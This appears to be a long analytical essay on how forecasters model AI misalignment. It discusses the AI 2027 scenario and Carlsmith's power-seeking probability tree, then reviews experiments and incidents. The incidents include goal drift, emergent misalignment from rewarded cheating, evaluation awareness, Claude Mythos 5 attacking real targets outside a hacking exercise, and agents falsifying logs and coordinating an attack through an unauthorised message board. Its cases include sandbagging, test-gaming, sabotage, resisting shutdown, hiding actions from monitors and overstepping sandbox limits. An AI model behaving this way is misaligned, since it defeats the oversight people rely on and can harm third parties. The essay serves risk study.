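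Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who correctly predicted AI's abilities have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, and that many of their methods don't carry over. Success in predicting AI's abilities may also be a poor guide to someone's judgment about misalignment, where forecasters have relied on conceptual arguments instead of trend lines. Neither Cotra's error about algorithms nor Yudkowsky's better guess about the date is a reason to accept or dismiss their views on deception.

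## Scenarios, probability trees and judgement alongside the numbers

Forecasters can write about goals and deception without putting them into an equation. The AI Futures Project did this in *AI 2027*, publishing a story alongside a set of forecasting models.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through several generations of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-2 as mostly aligned, with a habit of telling people what they want to hear. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and is honest only about things its training process can check. OpenBrain catches it in a lie less and less often, because it has become either more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and works against the company to achieve them.

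The story also explains how Agent-3's goals drift. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and at first this works. Then the company trains it on long, difficult tasks, where strict honesty sometimes lowers its score. Agent-3 comes to interpret "honest" more loosely, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. It has also learned to gather information and resources to be more helpful, and it gradually starts to want them for their own sake.

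Agent-4 does most of its research well, but it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It recognises safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its usual work. It also designs a successor that will be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain's written rules. When signs of sabotage emerge, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer design and narrowly succeed.

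The scenario includes all five claims of the verbal case and the connections between them. For example, deception keeps OpenBrain from correcting the misalignment until the company no longer can. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Eli Lifland put the point of no return in late 2027, about two years before the killing starts. In a growth model with a yearly chance of extinction, 2028 and 2029 would count as safe years, even though they come after that point.

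Writing the story also made the team answer questions that a general argument can skip. One was whether a misaligned AI would try to escape, as people often imagine. Agent-4 stays, because the leading companies own most of the advanced chips and an escaped AI would soon fall behind the ones still inside. By staying, it can also shape the next system and advise the people in charge. The team tried to write a good ending in which people had more than a few months to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics believable. That is useful to know, though it may reflect the team's assumptions as much as political reality.

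### How the story and the models fit together

The AI 2027 website has separate supplements on timelines, takeoff and goals. The timelines and takeoff supplements forecast only what AI will be able to do. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that people working without AI would need about 3.5 years to get from an AI that outperforms the best coders to one that outperforms the best AI researchers. They assumed that AI would make this work 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast by the end, which cuts the estimate to about four months.

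That calculation has no term for what the AI wants. In the story, however, Agent-4 holds back some research that would lead to its own replacement, partly to gain time to align its successor. An AI that did this would make takeoff slower, so the story contains a reason to doubt the forecast published beside it. (Lifland says Agent-4 couldn't hold back very much.)

According to Lifland, only the story's figures for computing power came, more or less, from a model the team ran before writing. The team finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, and these mainly explain the reasoning behind the story, although the takeoff forecast also helped the team space out events. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it.

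For the same reason, OpenBrain kept a clear lead over its American rivals even after the team began to expect a closer race. A model can be rerun with one number changed, but changing an assumption in a story may require writing a new one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is an alternative story in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists when the company tries to shut it down.

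The story's account of alignment isn't backed by a forecast like the one for takeoff. The team worked out its stages on a whiteboard. When the interviewer asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view when they started.

Lifland has since sketched a simple model in which the chance that an AI is aligned depends on how well the company's leaders make decisions and on how much computing power they use for alignment, compared with what they would use in an all-out push for capability. A fuller version would simulate development step by step, recording the AI's real goals, test results, what people believe about its goals and what they do next. Goal drift would then be a change in the AI's real goals, and deception would be one cause of a gap between those goals and what people believe about them. Lifland doesn't think the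 simulation would be very useful yet, because nobody has a good rule for how likely a given kind of training is to produce a given goal.

### Six guesses about an AI's goals

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, uses a real experiment similar to the imagined maze with red doors to show why such a rule is hard to find. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When they later put it elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top-right corner. Predicting which goal a network will learn is still largely guesswork.

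Kokotajlo therefore lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might have. He, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen each estimated how likely these kinds of goal were to play a prominent part in Agent-3's behaviour. An AI can have several goals, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What Agent-3 pursues | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
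| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or high scores | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that helped it score well, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland wrote one story together, but Kokotajlo thought an AI that cared about reward was ten times as likely as Larsen did. This disagreement isn't visible in the story, which had to give each AI one set of goals. Agent-4 ends up valuing knowledge, influence and its own survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%".

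Any detailed story will be improbable. If it contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 11%. Lifland also pointed out that a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any particular month, but has a 52% chance of happening within two years. A scenario can therefore leave out discontinuities just as a smooth curve does. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, although each one would have given critics something implausible to point to.

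### Six premises and one number

A probability tree can cover many stories at once, because it includes only the steps they share. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses one to estimate the chance that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The AI systems in question make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the tree is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

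| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
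| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell what changed his mind, though small increases across all of them could explain it. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points brings the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it below 2%.

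The tree doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability or on one AI taking over the world, so people who doubt either can still use it. It also allows for deception, which Carlsmith discusses as one reason people might use a dangerous system, and which affects the third and fourth premises. He later made a separate estimate for goal-directed AI that is trained with standard methods and is capable of strategic deception. He gave about a 25% chance that such an AI would behave well in training in order to gain power later. The tree's probabilities already allow for some deception, so readers can't simply multiply them by this 25%.

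Timing and feedback are harder to include. A system that fools its developers in 2030 counts the same as one that does so in 2069, although people would have much longer to prepare for the second. Carlsmith discusses the speed of takeoff, early warnings and how people might correct their mistakes, but in the calculation these mostly have to go into the 40% for the fifth premise.

A made-up example shows how much that one number can leave out. Suppose companies release fifty AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned, and people catch nine out of ten misaligned systems in time. If they treat each case as an isolated fault, the chance that at least one gets through is 39%. If they fix the underlying cause the first time they catch one, only the first misaligned system can do harm, and the chance falls to about 10%. If people catch only half of the misaligned systems because of deception,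 the two figures become 92% and 50%. Someone could put any of these four numbers into the tree, but would first have to work out the effect of learning separately.

### Does a longer argument look less likely?

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published with Carlsmith's replies, argues that trees like this one push the answer down because people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give every stage about 50%, a three-stage argument comes out at 12.5% and a six-stage argument at 1.6%, whatever it is about.

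The same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. If the probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that the answer can depend on which outcome the author splits into stages.

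Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have several parts, and that the skill is in dividing them in the right places. He thought an argument about AI catastrophe needed at least three parts: AI arrives, alignment is hard and people fail to deal with it. He also objected that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might still solve the problem if it is easy.

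The objection is strongest when the stages have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people are generally bad at managing AI. If they are, each of three premises is 90% likely, and if they aren't, each is 10% likely. Taken separately, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But the premises tend to be true together, so the real chance is 36.5%. A tree gives the right answer if the first premise is given 50%, the second 82% given the first, and the third 89% given both. Carlsmith's tree uses conditional probabilities of this kind, but it is easy to set the later ones too low.

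Soares also argued that if the first two stages on someone's list come true, that person probably understands something, so the remaining stages deserve more confidence. Carlsmith agreed, but saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to be related to when AI arrives.

*Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises the objection again, this time against a five-stage argument, and notes that even 90% at every stage leaves only 59% overall. But 59% is the right answer if each stage has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, so a critic has to show which of the probabilities is too low.

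The number of stages explains little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Carlsmith also gave a three-premise version, which again came to about 5%. Soares put his own figures of 85%, 95% and 95% into that version and got 77%. They disagreed only moderately about whether such AI would exist by 2070. If it did, the chance of catastrophe was roughly 8% on Carlsmith's numbers and 90% on Soares's. The tree helps to show that they disagreed mostly about how hard alignment is and whether people could cope if they got it wrong, but it can't resolve that disagreement.

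### Changing the answer by hand

A forecaster can also run a model and then adjust the result for whatever it leaves out, producing an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings, gave late 2030 as the median date for full automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also raised, from 43% to 60%, the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years, largely because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

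These changes are substantial, but none of those reasons concerns the AI's goals. Brendan Halstead, the creator of the model who suspected that poor alignment could hold up the automation of coding, did account for alignment in August 2026, but only as a source of delay. He lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He had several reasons, some of which pointed towards earlier dates, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to alignment.

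It is hard to know whether such adjustments improve a forecast. Lifland had made one before, when he moved the original *AI 2027* model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he was glad he had, because his revised model produced later dates. But if AI keeps progressing at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which is within the range the forecasters estimated in August 2026, full automation of coding will arrive in mid-2027 and the unadjusted date will probably prove closer. The event hasn't happened yet, so both assessments only compare one forecast with another.

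Even the outcome would be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose a reader has equal confidence in the model's 43% and Lifland's 60%. The reader's confidence in Lifland's figure should rise only to 58% if superintelligence follows within three years, and fall only to 41% if it doesn't. There will probably be only one takeoff to learn from, and if the verbal case for AI risk is right, people may be unable to use what they learn.

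Readers also need to know what the forecaster has already taken into account. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. But the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had assumed there would be no slowdown. They now say that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo had also mentioned that private information pushed him towards earlier dates, but readers could not assess that information.

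Other adjustments are easier to inspect. Halstead thought the model's longest takeoffs were unlikely because AI would speed up the design and production of chips. So he gave each simulation a maximum length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year takeoff stays at eight half the time, and otherwise becomes five or two. The limits are guesses, but another forecaster can change them and see how the results change, which isn't possible with a general feeling that the model is too slow.

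### What readers noticed

Publishing the details doesn't guarantee that people will use them. One critic complained that Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. But the 80% was his probability that there would be strong incentives to build and use a particular kind of AI, and someone might build it without strong incentives.

*AI 2027* included its team's later median dates alongside the story, but Lifland said that many readers focused on 2027, more than the team had expected, and that the title was partly to blame. He also thought the story had helped, because people who came to AI safety through it probably had a clearer idea of what might go wrong.

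When the team later released its new model, the website's front page showed results with Lifland's settings. Journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, although a label beside the graphs named Lifland. Lifland thought this happened because Kokotajlo was better known, and concluded that displaying Kokotajlo's numbers was better.

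## Experiments and incidents that measure what the models omit

Lifland's simulation has no rule for how training produces goals. Since 2025, researchers have measured parts of such a rule, and two incidents in July 2026 added evidence from real attacks. Some of the results are numbers a modeller could use, though usually to answer a narrower question than how likely a catastrophe is.

### Drift during a task

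Arike and colleagues tested four AI systems from 2024 in a simulated investment fund. When the instructions simply named profit as the goal and the news and emails favoured lower emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 out of 1. With the goals reversed, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the named goal was the system's only goal.

Another version more closely matched the worry that a means can become an end. The system had instructions to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more most systems kept favouring profit afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Over 240 runs, its purchases never drifted from the assigned goal, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

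The drift seems to have come from something like habit. When the experimenters replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions explained little of it. When they filled the record with examples of the system answering in gibberish, drift grew with the number of examples. They concluded that the systems were copying their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. Copying past behaviour is different from having money as a goal in itself. A system that is only copying should recover if it starts again with an empty record, whereas a goal learned in training would remain. The experiment covered only goals that came from instructions.

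Newer systems resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with seven of them, and none drifted noticeably over thirty steps. But when these systems took over a fund that the older GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, several continued the drift. Some stated the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. Only GPT-5.1 kept to the right goal throughout.

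It isn't always clear that a goal has changed in these cases. In one test, systems put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the system to use the whole budget, but it could also be carelessness. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly once the instructions were more explicit. How well a system followed its original instructions when a user contradicted them also did not predict its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did this better than Gemini 2.5 Flash but was notably prone to drift in other tests.

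For a modeller, the most useful part of this experiment is the handover. The earlier example, in which each generation of AI had a 2% chance of losing its intended aims, assumed that lost aims never come back. If each new system instead has a probability c of restoring them, and d is the probability of losing them, the share of systems with the wrong aims eventually settles at

d / (d + c)

If the chance of drift, d, is 2%, the share of systems that end up with the wrong aims is about 2% when the chance of recovery, c, is 90%, and 17% when c is 10%. If c is zero, every system ends up with the wrong aims. The chance of recovery can therefore matter as much as the chance of drift. Handover experiments are a way to estimate it, but only for systems that read a predecessor's records. A system that its predecessor helped to train might recover less often.

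### Misconduct that spreads in training

Goals can also change in training, sometimes in ways that seem to have little to do with the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security, so the model had apparently generalized from the bad intent that the original examples implied.

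Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave an AI system information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the experimenters told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

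OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracks a similar change over the course of training o3-mini. Deception about tool use and sabotage of oversight both increased in the version that learned to exploit flaws in its reward, and both decreased in the comparison version.

These results link rewarded cheating to later misconduct, which most formal models treat separately. In Pinter's economy, for example, agents pursue test scores, but doing so never changes their goals. A modeller could make later misconduct depend on how much cheating the developer rewarded, and fit that relationship to curves like those from o3-mini.

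A single number for the spread would be too crude, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread varied a good deal from question to question. They could partly predict where it would appear by looking at the system's internal activity before the narrow training began. They also tried different training schedules, but none produced a system that behaved clearly better and had learned the narrow task equally well.

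Betley and colleagues deliberately chose the bad training data and picked questions that would bring out the effect, so the 20% figure is also not a rate for ordinary use. Their experiment shows that a small amount of training can change behaviour widely, which the verbal argument had suggested only in general terms. It does not show how often this happens by accident.

### What AI systems work out about their tests

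One condition that Hubinger and colleagues set for deceptive behaviour was that a system must be able to model what its trainers are selecting for. There is now some evidence of a system doing this without being asked. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed in transcripts from routine tests that GLM-5.3 was reasoning about how its actions might affect later training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. The test materials didn't mention training or future systems.

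In these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could protect bad goals, as it does for the robot that goes to corner A so that it can later go to corner B. Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. They want developers to look for it throughout training, because that is when faking good behaviour would preserve a goal. Their findings give modellers a reason to include deception, but they report only that it happens "occasionally", which doesn't provide a rate to use.

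AI systems also misinterpret their tests. OpenAI describes how a system might correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that always following instructions will earn it reward. If the test is whether it refuses dangerous instructions, its attempt to pass would make it fail. OpenAI found some of this reasoning so convoluted that it was hard to tell whether the system thought it was being tested.

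In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents were deceptive about their actions, as opposed to their aims. They falsified parts of their activity records to hide cheating from an automated scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found such falsification, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators concentrated on agents involved in the incident, so 7% isn't a general rate of deception, but the finding shows that a modeller shouldn't assume activity records are completely accurate.

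In some settings, AI models now very often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents such results as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI.

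A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic used an AI judge and readings of the model's internal activity to estimate how often awareness of a test affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for barely estimating whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Turning test results into a hazard rate requires both estimates.

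### Why a test result is a poor hazard rate

The two can be far apart. Suppose three AI systems each suspect they are being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, and each misbehaves in 1% of its tests.

| How the system reacts to a suspected test | Misconduct when it suspects a test | Misconduct when it doesn't | Misconduct in tests | Misconduct in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well until it seems safe not to | 0% | 25% | 1% | 22.5% |
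| Behaves the same | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Treats it as a game without victims | 1.04% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |

The test results are identical, but misconduct in real use differs by a factor of more than 200. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1% figure more precise.

Testers could instead count only the cases where the system did not suspect it was being tested, but there may be few of them. If a system never misbehaves in 1,000 tests and all of them count, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. If only 40 count, the limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual, for instance because the tasks were too simple to offer much opportunity for misconduct.

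An incident at AISI shows why nobody can assume that systems always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Test results therefore may not be a lower limit on misbehaviour. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the system took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

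AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the system frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, as it had in the original incident. That looks like the third row of the table, in which tests overstate the danger. But the system also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its claim that the targets were simulated may sometimes have been an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in other companies' systems, and advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the system claims to believe that nothing is real.

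Nine runs out of 43 is a misconduct rate of 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. To turn even an accurate rate into a yearly chance of catastrophe, a modeller also needs the number of similar occasions in a year and the chance that one unsanctioned action ends in catastrophe. Suppose there are a million such occasions a year, with misconduct in 20% of them. If one unsanctioned action in 100 million is catastrophic, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2%. If one in a million is, the yearly chance is 18%. No experiment has measured how often an unsanctioned action is catastrophic, and that number affects the result far more than whether the misconduct rate is 11% or 35%.

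Monitors also miss some cases. AISI describes its figures for cheating as lower bounds, and it checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. If a monitor catches 80% of the known examples and flags 4% of runs, dividing 4% by 80% gives an estimated true rate of 5%. This correction works only if the unknown cases are no better hidden than the known ones, and a deceptive system would try to hide its cheating better.

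Anthropic had to deal with all of this in its August 2026 risk report. The report divides the risk from misalignment into types and argues, for most of them, that the misalignment is unlikely or that people would probably catch it in time. Much of the argument depends on the premise that Anthropic's systems are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. If that premise is wrong, several of the reassuring estimates fail together. The model therefore includes deception, but Anthropic argues that it is mostly beyond its current systems.

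In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based that guess mainly on the limits of what the systems could do, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

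If the hazard is low because AI has limited ability, it should rise as AI improves, as it does in Gan's model. This year's estimate would then be a poor guide to next year's.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

AI abilities can rise very quickly on some measures. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would have grown less than fivefold over the same eight months.

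A jump like this can happen without a sudden change inside the AI. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the AI's chance of a mistake at each step halves every two months.

| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 73% |

In 2023, researchers were reporting that language models suddenly gained new abilities, such as arithmetic, as they got bigger. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo found that these sudden gains became gradual when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

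Nobody has shown that this explains ARC-AGI-3. The example above uses made-up numbers, and a proper test would need step-by-step results from systems released between March and November. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's systems, so nearly 30 points depended on the set-up.

For risk, the right-or-wrong score may be the one that matters, although the scoring argument is sometimes taken as reassurance that AI has no real jumps. An AI that completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to seize control of a data centre has not seized it. Even if its error rate at each step falls smoothly, its chance of completing all 50 rises from almost zero to very high within a few months.

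Forecasters could include this effect by modelling mistakes at each step and then calculating the chance of finishing the whole task, but the steps are hard to identify in advance. In March, a forecaster who saw only a score near zero couldn't have distinguished a system that made mistakes at 10% of steps from one that made them at 30%, although the first would be much closer to success. A new method might also let an AI skip half the steps, which a trend in mistakes would not predict. Schaeffer and his colleagues explained why some reported jumps were artefacts of scoring, but did not claim that a real jump was impossible.

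### Seven hundred agents and one attack

Most calculations in the formal models treat AI agents as separate decision-makers. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far about what happens when agents act together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

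The agents that joined the group made up 58% of those known to have used the board, but under 4% of all the agents launched. Few agents found the board, and most of those that did joined. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve. A model would need at least two probabilities, one for finding the group and one for joining it, and the second probably depends on how many agents have already joined.

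Average misconduct rates don't measure this kind of dependence. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of joining an attack that needs at least 100 of them. If they decide independently, about 12 join, and the chance of reaching 100 is practically zero. If they all copy the first agent, there is a 1% chance that all 1,200 join. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would measure a 1% rate in both cases.

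Pinter's model has independent agents in one version and a single controller in another, but neither has a leader that emerges from the group. The agents on the board were between these extremes. One took on the role of coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR's investigators found nine that had at some point received work traceable to it.

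Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. Pinter's agents would never do this. Economists have models of groups whose members make sacrifices for one another, so this behaviour could be modelled. But a modeller would first have to know whether these agents cared about the group or expected to benefit later, and that may not be clear from the transcripts.

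METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the huge amount of text. Their data missed a small part of the activity. The main numbers are probably about right, but they come from one incident with one company's agents, so a modeller who fitted a curve to them would be guessing about every other case.

The incident also can't show how large such a group might become, because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Messages had peaked the day before, when about 60% of them concerned the attack, and the board gradually went quiet after the runs ended.
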